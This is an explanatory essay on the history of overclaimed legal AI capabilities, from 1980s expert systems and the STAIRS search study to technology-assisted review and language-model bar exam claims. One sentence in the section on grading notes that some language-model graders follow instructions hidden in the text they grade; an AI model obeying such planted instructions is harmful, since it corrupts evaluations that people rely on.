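# What decades of legal AI overclaiming show about trusting capability announcements

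## Legal tasks, capability claims and what checking them takes

Legal AI is software that does, or helps with, work that people would otherwise take to a lawyer. Companies were selling computer searches of the full text of court decisions by the 1970s. Legal expert systems, which apply hand-written rules of law to facts that a user types in, were prominent in the 1980s. Researchers have also built programs that forecast court decisions, and the newest systems are the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers or sellers of each kind of software announced that it could do some or all of a lawyer's job. When anyone tested the software, it often did less than announced, though some of the claims held up. Lawyers, clients and courts had to decide which claims to believe before they knew which were true, and readers of AI companies' announcements today are in much the same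 position.

A capability claim is a public statement that a system can do a named task at a stated level. Much of the trouble in the history of legal AI begins with announcements that don't specify the task or the level.

### What lawyers do

Software makers have targeted several parts of a lawyer's job: finding the law that governs a question, reviewing documents, drafting contracts and court papers, predicting how a court will decide, advising clients, and arguing before a judge. Lawyers spend very different amounts of time on these tasks. In *Can Robots Be Lawyers?*, Remus and Levy (2017) sorted invoices that law firms sent to corporate clients between 2012 and early 2015 into thirteen task categories. In firms with more than 1,000 lawyers, legal analysis and strategy accounted for 28.5% of billed hours, court appearances and preparation for 13.9%, legal writing for 11.4%, and advising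 clients for 9.3%. Document review accounted for 4.1% and legal research for 0.5%.

The research figure is probably too low, because clients dislike paying for research and, according to one of Remus and Levy's interviewees, firms may bill the time under another heading. The data also leave out solo practitioners, who make up about 40% of practising lawyers, and the contract attorneys who by then did much of the document review. Despite these limits, the data help in judging a famous *New York Times* headline from March 2011, "Armies of Expensive Lawyers, Replaced by Cheaper Software". The article was about discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side searches its records for documents it must hand to the other. A program that did all the document review on those invoices perfectly would have left more than nine-tenths of the big firms' billed hours unchanged.

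### The four parts of a capability claim

Checking a capability claim requires knowing the task, the level, the conditions and the evidence. The task is the piece of work, defined narrowly enough that two people can agree on whether the software has done it. The level is how well the software does the task compared with a specialist, a first-year associate, or the user's realistic alternative, which may be no lawyer at all.

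Conditions are the circumstances in which that level holds. They include the country whose law applies, the documents the software receives, the skill of the person giving it instructions, and whether a lawyer corrects the output before anyone relies on it. Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024) point out in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* that even reordering the worked examples in a prompt, the text that instructs a language model, can change the model's performance by double-digit percentage points.

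Evidence means the test behind a claim and who ran it. The best kind is an independent test, which is designed, run and published by people whom the seller does not pay and cannot overrule. *Typology of Legal Technologies* (Diver, McBride and colleagues, 2022) uses a more modest method that outsiders can follow without access to the software. For 30 applications, research papers and datasets, it compares the claims of developers and providers with the public material offered in support.

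DoNotPay, a subscription service, advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer-protection agency, later barred it from such advertising unless it had evidence. "Lawyer" is an occupation, so the task could be any or all of Remus and Levy's thirteen categories. The slogan also gives no level of performance, conditions or evidence, so nobody can tell what would count as failure or design a test that would refute it. A checkable claim might be that the program drafts letters demanding the return of rental deposits under California law, and that three housing lawyers judged 180 out of 200 letters fit to send without knowing whether a person or the program had written each one. The claim could also include the fact that a university chose the disputes and published the ratings.

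### Recall, precision, base rates and hallucination

The level of performance in a claim is usually a number, and the same few measures recur. Recall is the share of all relevant documents that a search finds. Precision is the share of items found or flagged that are actually relevant or wrong. Suppose a company's files hold 50,000 documents, of which 1,000 bear on a lawsuit, and a search returns 500, of which 400 are relevant. Precision is 80% and recall is 40%. A lawyer can work out the precision by reading the 500 results, but estimating recall also requires sampling the 49,500 documents that the search left behind, because the 600 relevant documents it missed are among them.

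A base rate is how often an outcome occurs in the real population of cases. If a court dismisses 70% of appeals, a program that always answers "dismissed" is right 70% of the time without any legal analysis. Base rates also affect how often a warning is correct. Suppose a tool flags 90% of the defendants who will go on to commit a violent offence and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If one defendant in ten commits such an offence, half of those flagged are true cases. If one in a hundred does, the share drops to about 8% with the same tool. Kapoor and colleagues cite a real difference of this size. Violent reoffending in Cook County, Illinois, was ten times rarer than in the nationwide data used for the Public Safety Assessment, a risk tool whose scores can affect whether a US defendant gets bail.

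A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact, though studies differ on the exact definition. In legal work it may be a court decision that does not exist, or a real decision cited for something the judges never held. The two differ in checkability, which is how easily and reliably an outsider can tell whether an output is right. A database query settles whether a case exists, but deciding whether it supports the claim it is cited for requires reading it. The results in *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) suggest that reviewers who only confirm that a case exists may miss this second kind of error. Software does not yet remove the need for human checking. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tested how well AI systems could find hallucinations that researchers had planted in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. The best model's F1 score, which combines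 precision and recall, was 68.8%, and misrepresented content was the hardest type for every system to detect.

Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, distinguishes errors of commission from errors of omission. A reader can find an error of commission, such as a misquoted source, by comparing the output with the record, but finding an error of omission, such as a controlling precedent that the software missed, requires redoing the work. In document review, a patient tester can at least estimate the omissions because the collection of documents is finite. A generated brief has no fixed collection to check against. Williams adds that a lawyer deciding how far to rely on a tool needs to know how often it fails, how badly, and how likely someone is to catch the failure in time. According to Williams, existing studies of legal AI measure only how often the tools fail.

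### Why the largest claims are the hardest to check

Some legal tasks are far easier to check than others, and Kapoor and colleagues use that difference to sort the uses of legal AI into three types. The first is information processing, which covers summarising, translating, redacting, finding documents and sorting requests for help by area of law. The second covers tasks that need creativity, reasoning or judgment, such as preparing a court filing or mediating a dispute. The third is prediction, which covers how a court will decide and whether a defendant will reoffend.

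How hard a task is to evaluate depends on whether it has a clear correct answer and whether the software has the relevant facts as input. Sorting requests by area of law largely meets both conditions, and a tester can compare the program's labels with those of lawyers. A court filing has no single correct answer, since competent lawyers would pursue different strategies. Predictions can eventually be checked against the outcome, but the data lack much of what determines it, such as one judge's reading of the arguments or a defendant's intentions.

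Kapoor and colleagues argue that the tasks that would change the profession most are also the most prone to overoptimism. Better sorting or summarising changes little for experts, who have had software for it for years, and people without a law degree can do much of that work. Automating the drafting of filings would change a great deal, because legal expertise and labour are concentrated in that work. But drafting has no answer key, so evaluators tend to use a test that has one, typically an exam written for people.

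Exam scores can mislead in two ways. The first is contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes test material. Kapoor and colleagues give an example using programming puzzles from the website Codeforces, where OpenAI's GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before its training data ended and none of ten recent ones. The second is weak construct validity, meaning that a test does not measure what it is supposed to measure. Examiners assume that a person who passes can also do related work that the exam left out. That assumption is much less reliable for a program trained on thousands of similar questions.

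Real legal writing can be graded instead, but individual graders often disagree. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of methods for grading legal answers, recounts a 1968 study in which 17 US law professors marked the same essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, where 1 would be perfect agreement, while the average of all 17 had a reliability of 0.96. In a German mock exam, 15 or 16 markers graded each of 15 scripts, and the highest and lowest grades for a script were 6.47 points apart on average, on an 18-point scale. A panel of experts is therefore fairly reliable but expensive. Since 2025 the makers of legal benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems) have converged on a cheaper design, in which an expert writes a list of criteria for each task and a language model checks the answers against it. Nagl finds that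 criteria written for the particular task do more than anything else to make these automatic graders agree with human ones. The automatic graders still tend to favour long answers, and some follow instructions hidden in the text they are grading.

Buyers also cannot rely on the market to expose a poor product quickly. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes legal services as "credence goods", whose quality is hard to judge even in hindsight. For example, a client who wins a case may not be able to tell whether the lawyer helped or hurt it.

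The framework is a rule of thumb, with exceptions in both directions. *Will AI transform law?*, AI as Normal Technology's plain summary of the 2024 paper, singles out spotting errors in filings. This takes some reasoning, but the outcome is well defined and everything needed is in the documents. The US Social Security Administration already uses a simple system that can catch decisions that deny benefits without addressing one of the applicant's medical claims. Document search, on the other hand, counts as information processing, but establishing its recall takes a lot of work.

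A machine may be able to do a task even if its performance is hard to evaluate. The paper's doubts about language models' abilities concerned the models of early 2024, and later models need their own tests. Its point about missing answer keys applies to strong and weak models alike, and poor measurement could hide a real success as easily as it could suggest a false one. If the errors lean towards optimism, the most likely reason is that the people who stage demonstrations are usually those with the most to gain from a favourable result.

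### Four kinds of gap

When an announcement and the evidence come apart, the claim may be false, untested, true of a different task, or merely early.

A claim is false if a fair test shows that the system cannot do the named task at the stated level. It is untested if nobody, including the seller, has measured the performance. An untested claim may be true, so it is sensible to withhold belief and ask for the test. American consumer law recognises both faults. The FTC's January 2025 complaint *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc* distinguishes false claims from claims that the company had not substantiated when it made them.

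A misleading claim is harder to spot when its number is correct but measures a different task. When OpenAI announced in 2023 that GPT-4 had scored "around the top 10% of test takers" on a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for US lawyers, many people took the score as evidence of how well it could practice law. Kapoor and colleagues object that answering bar exam questions is not a lawyer's job, which would apply even if the percentile were exactly right.

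This kind of slippage is also common outside law. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks, examining the ability each was meant to measure, the task chosen to represent it, the scoring, and the conclusion drawn. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. The models' ranking on one widely reported test of social bias was more similar to their ranking on reasoning tests than to their ranking on other bias tests.

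An early claim is false when made but comes true later. By 2017 the legal research company ROSS Intelligence was advertising a "Super Intelligent Attorney" that would take a question in plain English and return an answer with citations. Williams notes that generative AI is now part of the research platforms lawyers use daily, so the kind of product ROSS described has become ordinary, whatever the quality of its answers. But the maker of any failed claim can say it was only early, unless the claim included a date. Curl and colleagues quote a prediction that AI could "replace traditional lawyers by 2035", which can be judged in 2035. Remus and Levy complained of forecasts set in an undefined future, which no evidence can refute. For more than 60 years, people have believed that software able to predict judges' decisions would arrive soon. Even when a claim does come true later, that doesn't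 help customers who relied on the product in the year it was announced, because they got the product as it was then.

The same claim can change category as evidence comes in, most often from untested to false or to true. The main claims in the legal record, with their type of task in the framework of Kapoor and colleagues, are these:

| Date | Who made the claim | Claim | Type of task |
|---|---|---|---|
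| 1980s | Builders of legal expert systems | Hand-written rules let a program reach the answer a legal expert would give | Judgment |
| 1985 | Lawyers using a full-text search system | Their searches had found at least three-quarters of the relevant documents | Information processing |
| 2011 | *New York Times* headline | Cheaper software replaces "armies of expensive lawyers" | Information processing |
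| 2016 | Academic researchers | A program predicts decisions of the European Court of Human Rights | Prediction |
| By 2017 | ROSS Intelligence | A "Super Intelligent Attorney" answers legal questions with citations | Information processing and judgment |
| 2018 | LawGeex, a contract-review company | Software spots problems in confidentiality agreements more accurately than lawyers | Information processing |
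| By January 2023 | DoNotPay | "The world's first robot lawyer" | Judgment |
| March 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 scores around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam | Judgment, tested by exam |
| From 2023 | Sellers of legal research tools | Citations or answers are free of hallucination | Information processing |

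## Expert systems of the 1980s that were demonstrated but hardly used

The idea that hand-written rules could give a legal expert's answer came from other fields. In the 1970s researchers built expert systems for medicine, chemistry and mineral exploration, the best known of which was Mycin, which advised doctors on antimicrobial drugs. Law looked easier than medicine because its rules were already in print and didn't have to be obtained from specialists. In *Artificial Intelligence, Expert Systems and Law*, Susskind, a British lawyer who helped build a later program, counted about 30 sustained legal projects worldwide between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. He supported the field but reported in 1990 that investors had so far earned little from it.

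### How a program applies a statute

A legal expert system stores its rules in if-then form and uses an inference engine to work out what follows from them and the user's facts. The most famous example came from Robert Kowalski's group at Imperial College London. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri et al., 1986) describes how the group translated much of a 1981 citizenship statute into Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of logical statements.

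The Act begins with people born in the United Kingdom after it came into force. Such a person is a British citizen if, at the time of the birth, either parent is a British citizen or is settled in the country. Slightly simplified, the group's rule is:

x acquires British citizenship on date y under section 1(1) if
- x was born in the UK on date y, and
- date y is no earlier than 1 January 1983, and
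- on that date x had a parent who was a British citizen or settled in the UK.

The engine works backwards from the question. In the paper's example, a user asks whether a boy called Peter was a British citizen on 16 January 1984. The engine finds a rule that ends in that conclusion and takes its conditions one at a time. For each condition, it looks for a rule that would establish it and, if there is none, prompts the user. The user enters Peter's date of birth, 3 May 1983, and confirms that he was born in the UK, which satisfies the first two conditions. The third requires a qualifying parent. The user names the father, William, and the engine establishes William's citizenship through section 11, which covers people who already held the older citizenship of the United Kingdom and Colonies. After checking that Peter has not died, renounced citizenship or lost it, the program answers that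 Peter is a citizen under section 1(1).

The user can type "why" at any point to see which rule prompted a question, or "how" to see the chain of rules behind an answer. In *Deep Models, Normative Reasoning and Legal Expert Systems*, Bench-Capon (1989) argues that explanations matter more in law than in medicine, because a doctor may accept a correct diagnosis without the reasoning, but a legal decision is worthless without a valid argument for it.

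### Where the rules run out

Peter's case is easy because almost every question concerns a date, a place or a parent. The exception is whether William had the right of abode in Britain under the Immigration Act 1971, which the user answers by typing "yes". That is a question of law, and a family unsure of the answer might well take it to a lawyer. Sergot and colleagues suggest putting it to a human expert, or to a second program containing the 1971 Act.

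Statutes leave some terms undefined, such as "good character" and "sufficient knowledge of English" in the Nationality Act. Lawyers call such terms open-textured, because courts settle their limits case by case. The program assumes that the vague condition holds and gives a qualified answer, for example that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. The user has to decide whether he is.

Programmers can add rules drawn from past cases, but those rules have gaps too. Bench-Capon gives the example of British social security law, under which an office refused a late claim for benefit unless the claimant had "good cause" for the delay. Past decisions established that being housebound by illness was good cause, unless the claimant lived with someone who could reasonably be expected to send the claim in. Suppose the cases also established that a twelve-year-old can be expected to post a letter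 and a three-year-old cannot. Neither rule settles the claim of someone who lives with a six-year-old. To decide it, an official has to consider how children develop and perhaps how far away the post box is, and the legislation doesn't cover either.

The Imperial program normally treats whatever it cannot prove as false, a convention called negation as failure. This works well for exceptions, which the program treats as not applying unless something shows that they do. It fails for newborns found abandoned in the UK, because the Act presumes that they have a qualifying parent unless someone shows otherwise. Treating their unknown parents as non-qualifying would deny citizenship to the children whom the section protects. The group avoided this by having the program prompt the user for the parents' status, and only once both parents are known. The program accepts the user's answers even on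 disputed facts, and cannot weigh one witness against another.

Finally, the program contains only one interpretation of the Act. The section on abandoned babies implies that they are citizens from birth, but the group's rules start their citizenship on the day someone finds them, because the date of birth may be unknown. That is a sensible approximation, but it is also an interpretation. Kowalski and Sergot accepted the general point in *The Use of Logical Models in Legal Problem Solving* (1990). They thought that programs with one fixed interpretation could help with routine administration, but that ambiguous or vague law needed programs with several, possibly conflicting, interpretations, which would also be better at advising citizens.

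### The promises and the money

Sergot and colleagues claimed little for their program. They wrote that they had never meant to build a fully functional system and had not addressed "the broad and much more difficult problem of simulating legal reasoning". In July and August 1983 Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages into about 500 rules without expert legal help. The group's small computer ran about 150 of them, and by the time of the article nobody had moved the full set to a larger machine. They tried the program on a limited number of real and imaginary people, and in January 1984 demonstrated it to Home Office officials who had helped draft the Act.

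Members of the group had made bolder claims elsewhere. *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System* (Leith, 2010) quotes Sergot's 1982 prediction that once the law was in logical form, "that formulation can function as a program which interprets the law". In 1980 Kowalski had declared that there was "only one intelligent way to process information", which was deduction. Leith also recalls a wider promise of the period, that expert systems would make good legal advice cheap and available to everyone. Sadri's translation could not support that promise, and the 1990 article by Kowalski and Sergot implies that programs encoding a single interpretation of the law were unsuited to it.

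Leith is a partisan source. He began a doctorate on legal expert systems in about 1981 and soon turned against them. His examiners, one of whom favoured Prolog, told him to cover logic programming more fully. He published the extra work in 1986 as an attack called *Fundamental Errors in Legal Logic Programming*.

Leith places much of the blame on the Alvey programme, the British government's plan to strengthen the country's computing industry through joint research by companies and universities. According to Hansard (1983), the official record of Parliament, the research would cost about £350 million over five years, and the government would pay half the cost of the industrial work. A minister's answer in Hansard (1985) put the government's share at £200 million. By then the government had allocated £133 million of this to 192 projects approved by the programme's directorate, but had not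 yet paid it all out. Leith also gives the £200 million figure, which covered research across advanced computing, with law only a small part.

Leith also writes that Alvey heavily funded the Imperial group's legal work, but the 1986 article on the Nationality Act credits the Science and Engineering Research Council instead. Alvey did fund other legal research at Imperial. *Support for Policy Makers* (Bench-Capon, 1987), written at the college, describes a five-year Alvey project to build decision aids for large organisations that administer legislation, with the Department of Health and Social Security as the test case. The project was a demonstrator, and its partners did not intend the department to use the final results.

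### Few users and fewer tests

The Latent Damage System got further than most, and the legal publisher Butterworths released it in 1988. It covered the Latent Damage Act 1986, which sets time limits for suing over damage that comes to light late, such as cracks caused by a building's faulty foundations. Susskind built the system with Philip Capper, a lawyer who had co-written the first book on the Act. It was meant for lawyers who knew the law of negligence but not this part of it.

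Bench-Capon quotes Susskind's estimate that a competent lawyer would need five to ten hours to understand the Act, but could solve a latent damage problem with the program in five to ten minutes. This was more specific than most claims of the time because it named the user and the task. But the estimate came from one of the program's makers, and it compared the time needed to gain a reusable understanding of the whole Act with the time needed to get one answer. Bench-Capon thought the estimate too modest, because the program's answers sometimes surprised Capper, who then decided that they were right. That is encouraging, but Capper was judging his own program. Neither Bench-Capon nor Susskind reports a proper test, in which lawyers would have solved the same problems, some with the program and some without, and someone else would have marked the answers.

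A second program, CASE, was meant to help magistrates in England and Wales choose sentences. Magistrates deal with less serious crimes. CASE's designer, David Bainbridge, wrote in 1990 that setting out the rules in a structured way "should improve the quality of the decision-making". According to Leith, CASE never left the demonstration stage. He doubts that magistrates wanted a machine to tell them how to sentence, and cites a 1976 study of their courts as a sign that technical law was not the hard part of their work.

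The programs that had inspired the legal ones had similar problems. Mycin performed well in the laboratory, but doctors did not use it on the wards. When a reviewer called the mineral-exploration program Prospector a "hundred million dollar success story", members of its own team wrote to the journal that the figure had "no factual basis". The makers of Dendral, a chemistry program, noted that users did not always report which problems they had solved with it, and saw this as partly a sign of success. Leith, who collected these cases, points out that a lack of reports more often means a program has no users.

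Susskind wanted the field to succeed, but his account of its problems is close to Leith's. He wrote that expert systems were too often "solutions looking for problems", and that it was "enormously difficult" to test the reliability and accuracy of the knowledge inside them. Developers also worried about who would be liable if a program's advice caused a loss, since no court had decided the question. This evidence does not prove that lawyers ignored every system on the market. Leith names only one legal program that never got past demonstrations, and he gives no figures for how many lawyers used the Latent Damage System. The claim of expert performance was untested for most of the legal programs, which is a weaker finding than Leith's verdict that there was no success at all.

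### Leith's explanation and the replies

Leith argues that the builders misunderstood law. Many British law teachers at the time followed the philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who held that lawyers agree on most of the law and that doubt arises only at its edges. If so, a programmer could capture most of what a lawyer knows by collecting the agreed rules. But the barristers Leith and John Morison interviewed, who argue cases in British courts, valued knowing procedure more than knowing legal rules, and worried constantly about what the facts were and how to present them. One said that success in almost every case depended on the judge. Leith imagines two opposing sides in court, each showing the judge a printout from its own expert system as evidence that it should win.

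Bench-Capon had already given a good answer to this, which is that cases that reach a court are a poor sample of legal decisions, because nobody needs a judge when the rule plainly applies. Benefits and tax officials, many of whom have no legal training, make large numbers of legal decisions, mostly by applying rules routinely. Some people who consult a lawyer have no case, and a simple program could show them that. The barristers and Bench-Capon can both be right, because a barrister and a benefits clerk do different work. Much of the overclaiming came from presenting software suited to the clerk's job as if it had captured the barrister's expertise.

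Leith's complaint that nobody studied the users is harder to rebut, and Susskind's remark about solutions in search of problems supports it. Leith also charges that the Alvey programme rewarded researchers for making large claims and using the right buzzwords. This is plausible, and he watched it happen, but he doesn't compare funded projects with unfunded ones.

Kowalski replied in *The Guardian* in April 1987, and in 2002 Sergot published a portrait of Kowalski that, by Leith's account, rejects nearly all of Leith's criticisms. They had good reason to object on some points. Leith accuses the logic programmers of confusing ordinary if-then rules with counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened in other circumstances, but Sergot and colleagues treat counterfactuals as a separate and "notoriously difficult" problem. The Act grants citizenship to some people whose parent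 would have qualified had the parent not died, and the group wrote extra rules for these cases by hand.

Leith also quotes Kowalski's admission from 2001 that "we failed to live up to some of our most ambitious promises". But the promise Kowalski singled out was that logic programming would replace conventional programming languages, and the passage doesn't mention law. In 2010 Leith listed natural language processing among the Alvey topics that had not become central to computing. That judgment is doubtful, because natural language processing is now the basis of every chatbot.

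Whether the nationality program failed depends on its purpose. Susskind distinguishes "pragmatists", who want systems that people use, from "purists", who build programs to learn how legal reasoning works and may never need to finish them. The program did well as a purist's experiment. Translating the section on abandoned babies revealed that the Act makes no provision for a child whose parents turn up later and do not qualify.

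### Narrow rules that did work

One legal expert system of the period, the Retirement Pension Forecast and Advice System, was heavily used. It helped civil servants reply to people who asked what state pension they would get. Clerks working by hand had been slow and sometimes wrong, because the rules interacted in complicated ways and the rarer ones were easy to overlook. According to Bench-Capon, the program handled more than 300,000 cases a year and repaid its development cost in less than a year. Cases in which the applicant had worked abroad were easy to recognise, and a person dealt with them instead. Bench-Capon gives no error rate for the finished program, so the evidence that it saved money is better than the evidence that its letters were right.

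Leith maintains that any legal expert system said to be working proves, on inspection, to be unused, over-promoted and little more than a checklist. The pension system was clearly used, and the department got its savings. But Leith has a point about the checklist, since Bench-Capon concedes that the program needed no judgment and that programmers could have written it in an ordinary programming language.

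Guided legal forms also did well. Susskind names document assembly in the United States as the one part of the field that had brought good returns by 1990. A lawyer writes a template and specifies when to include each passage. The program then asks the user questions and produces the document. Tax-return software works much the same way, applying published rules to figures the user types in.

Legal expert systems need constant upkeep. Burkhard Schafer, a professor of computational legal theory at Edinburgh, recalled in a talk reported in Legal IT Insider's *AI* that large systems went out of date when Parliament passed a new rule. By then the academics who had built them had moved on, and the organisations that owned them often had nobody who could edit the code. Changes could be awkward even while the builders were still at work. Sergot and colleagues began with a simple rule for who counts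 as a parent, then reached a section under which a child born outside marriage becomes legitimate if the parents later marry. Parenthood now depended on the date, so they had to revise every rule that mentioned a parent. With hundreds of rules in place, they wrote, the ease of making a change was "largely a matter of luck". Tax rules change every year too, but tax software companies have paying customers and can employ people to keep the rules current.

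## Document searches that lawyers wrongly believed complete

Unlike most legal expert systems, full-text search had paying customers who relied on it in real lawsuits. The computer stored the words of every document, so a lawyer could type in a few terms and get back each document that contained them, without paying anyone to read the collection and assign subject headings. IBM sold a leading full-text search program, STAIRS (Storage and Information Retrieval System), partly for use in large lawsuits. According to *STAIRS Redux* (Blair, 1996), IBM said its internal studies showed that STAIRS could find 80–90% of the relevant documents. *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) reports that lawyers using STAIRS on a real case found an average of 20% of the relevant documents.

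### The STAIRS test

A company had assembled the collection of just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, to defend itself in court. A confidentiality agreement kept Blair and Maron from naming the case at the time, but it was a $237 million claim over delays, cost overruns and poor performance in the building of BART, the San Francisco area's rapid transit railway.

The two lawyers leading the defence wrote 51 requests for information. Two paralegals who knew both the case and the software turned each request into search terms and sent copies of what they found to the lawyer who had asked. The lawyer rated every document as vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant, and could ask for more searches as often as necessary. A search ended only when the lawyer confirmed in writing that the paralegals had found enough, which the lawyers themselves had defined as at least 75%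 of the relevant documents.

A random sample of the whole collection was little use for estimating recall, because for most requests less than 2% of the documents were relevant. Blair and Maron instead picked out groups of unretrieved documents likely to be rich in relevant ones, such as those that matched all but one of the search terms. They drew random samples from these groups and gave them to the lawyers to rate as if they were ordinary search results. The estimates left out relevant documents outside these groups, so true recall was probably lower. The researchers scored 40 requests and used the other 11 to check their sampling and look for bias.

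Average precision was 79% and average recall was 20%. Recall ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%, and only one search in 40 met the 75% standard, though the lawyers had approved them all. When the lawyers did their own searching on five requests, their recall averaged 15.2% against the paralegals' 10.7%, a difference that chance could explain.

The searches did better on the documents that mattered most. *Full Text Retrieval* (Blair, 1986) reported a recall of 48.2% for vital documents, give or take about 15 percentage points, but the lawyers had said they needed all of them. The 48.2% average also leaves out 13 requests for which nobody found a vital document anywhere. If each of those had at least one, the average drops to 32.6%.

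The study took six months and cost almost half a million dollars. The money came from the company being sued, where Blair worked at the time, not from IBM. The poor result is more believable because the company had reason to hope for a good one. Its apparent command of the documents had helped persuade the other side to settle the case shortly before the study, and it had other large lawsuits pending.

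### Why the lawyers thought they had finished

Suppose 1,000 documents are relevant to a request and a search returns 253, of which 200 are relevant. The lawyer who reads the results finds that 79% of them are useful, so the search appears to be working well. The lawyer never sees the 800 relevant documents it missed. In 1960, the information scientist Don Swanson called this the "fallacy of abundance," in which finding plenty on a subject creates the impression that little remains hidden.

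Blair checked whether the lawyers had simply mistaken precision for recall and found that they had not. On several requests, they asked for more searching even though over 75% of the first results were relevant. They sometimes remembered more documents than the search had found, and carried on, but by the end they always believed they had passed the target.

Over the course of a year, the same two lawyers and two paralegals had selected every document in the collection, which gave them an advantage most searchers lack. But they remembered the gist of the documents and not the wording, and STAIRS could search only for wording. IBM thought so highly of the four that it brought potential customers to watch them use the system. Those visitors would have seen mostly relevant results and had no way of seeing what was missing.

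Later searchers also overestimated how much they had found. In a 2009 experiment by Maureen Dostert and Diane Kelly, most participants thought they had found 51–60% of the relevant documents, but average recall was 7%.

### Why the right words were hard to guess

In one of the BART cases, a train ran through the station at Fremont, the end of the line, and into the parking lot. In an interview with Bauman (1994), in *Text retrieval*, Blair explained how the search for documents about it went wrong. The paralegals searched for words such as "Fremont", "accident" and "train". People who were angry about the crash used those words, but people who feared blame wrote about "the unfortunate incident" or "the incident of last Tuesday". The minutes of one meeting used none of the search terms and began, "We all know why we're here." A lawyer in a dispute about who was at fault may well want to read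 the evasive letters most.

Engineers' vocabulary caused similar trouble. A search for "trap correction" missed documents that called the same thing "wire warp" or the "shunt correction system". Its inventor called it the "Roman circle method", and engineers who tested it in another city called it the "air truck". Blair and Maron spent more than 40 hours tracing these names and stopped only because they ran out of time. For another request, the paralegals used three key terms, and the researchers later found 26 more that led to relevant documents. An engineer had spent 18 months compiling a thesaurus for STAIRS, at a cost of about $150,000. It linked technical terms but did not cover the ways people talked about the legal issues, and it found no relevant documents that ordinary searches had missed.

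A searcher could cast a wider net by using fewer words, but some single words brought back over 10,000 documents. The usual remedy was to require a second or third word as well, which also cut out relevant documents. Blair and Maron illustrated the effect with a calculation. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the searcher thinks of a certain word, and 70% of the relevant documents contain it. For a second word the figures are 50% and 60%. If all of these are independent, the chance that a search requiring both words finds a given relevant document is

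0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.126, or about 13%.

If a search requires five words and each of the ten steps has a probability of 0.7, the overall probability is 0.7^10, or less than 3%. This estimate is too low because it assumes independence, when documents on the same subject tend to share words, and because the paralegals ran many searches for each request. Still, each extra required word can only reduce the number of documents a search finds.

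### Salton's objection and Blair's reply

Blair and Maron had suggested that people should index large collections by hand. Gerard Salton, a Cornell computer scientist and pioneer of automatic text search, disagreed. In *Another Look at Automatic Text-Retrieval Systems*, Salton (1986) pointed out that they had not compared STAIRS with a hand-indexed system, and argued that the STAIRS results were typical and even rather good.

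Salton's main evidence came from Medlars, a medical literature service with more than 700,000 hand-indexed documents. Its narrowest searches had 80% precision and 19% recall, almost the same as the STAIRS results. Its broadest searches reached 89% recall at 20% precision, and users had to look through 500 to 600 documents. Salton concluded that searchers could choose high recall if they were willing to read more. In a test on 44,000 aerospace documents, searching the words of titles and abstracts found 78% of the relevant items, compared with 56% for hand indexing.

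In 1985, Blair and Maron compared full-text search to a combination lock whose maker leaves the customer to find the combination. The right search terms exist, but that is little help to someone who cannot guess them. Blair also doubted the older recall figures. Swanson had argued that several classic studies, including the Medlars one, used biased methods to count the documents that searches missed. Blair wrote that a careless evaluator is "continually the bearer of good news", because anyone who makes only a weak effort to find missed documents will report high recall.

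Blair and Maron (1990) replied formally to Salton in *Full-text information retrieval*. By 1996, Blair accepted that the case for simple full-text search had become stronger. Typing documents into STAIRS had cost $26 each, or about $1 million for the collection, but by then most documents started out as computer files. He also acknowledged that the study had never compared STAIRS with hand indexing.

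Salton was right that the experiment could not show hand indexing to be better. But he did not show that the lawyers had found more than Blair and Maron said, and he agreed that the lawyers needed higher recall, even at the expense of precision. His objection therefore doesn't change the gap between the 20% of relevant documents they found and the 75% they thought they had found. It does count against assuming that 20% applies to every search, as some lawyers later did. Bauman reported that other problems with managing the BART documents would have hampered any search method.

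### Software that learns from lawyers' labels

By the 2000s, lawsuits could involve millions of emails, and many lawyers assumed it was safest to have people read everything. The alternative became known as technology-assisted review. In its most common form, lawyers label some documents as relevant or not, and a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) learns from the labels and scores the rest. The lawyers review the highest-scoring documents, and the classifier learns from those decisions too. Lawyers don't have to guess every search phrase in advance, because the classifier can learn which words suggest relevance from the documents they have already marked relevant.

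From 2006, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested such methods publicly in the Legal Track of its annual Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where teams searched the same documents for the same mock lawsuits. In 2009 eleven teams, eight of them commercial, searched 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron, an energy company that had collapsed in 2001. Paid or volunteer reviewers labelled a sample for each request, teams could appeal against labels they thought wrong, and a senior lawyer made the final decision. e-Discovery Team's *The Legal Implications of What Science Says About Recall* (2012) gives a range of 9% to 86.5% for recall, the share of relevant documents found. A lawyer who bought a product because it was called "technology-assisted review" could have got recall at either end of that range.

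*Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) uses the 2009 data to compare two of the teams with the human reviewers. The University of Waterloo team used a classifier. The team from H5, a company, wrote many very precise search queries, each catching only a few documents, and kept measuring and revising the results. The human figures are estimates of how the reviewers would have done on the whole collection, based on their work on the samples.

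| Subject of the request | Recall, assisted | Recall, manual | Precision, assisted | Precision, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepay transactions | 77.8% | 75.6% | 91.2% | 5.0% |
| Transactions under an accounting standard | 67.3% | 79.9% | 88.4% | 26.7% |
| Financial forecasts | 86.5% | 25.2% | 69.2% | 12.5% |
| Destruction of documents | 76.2% | 36.9% | 84.4% | 25.5% |
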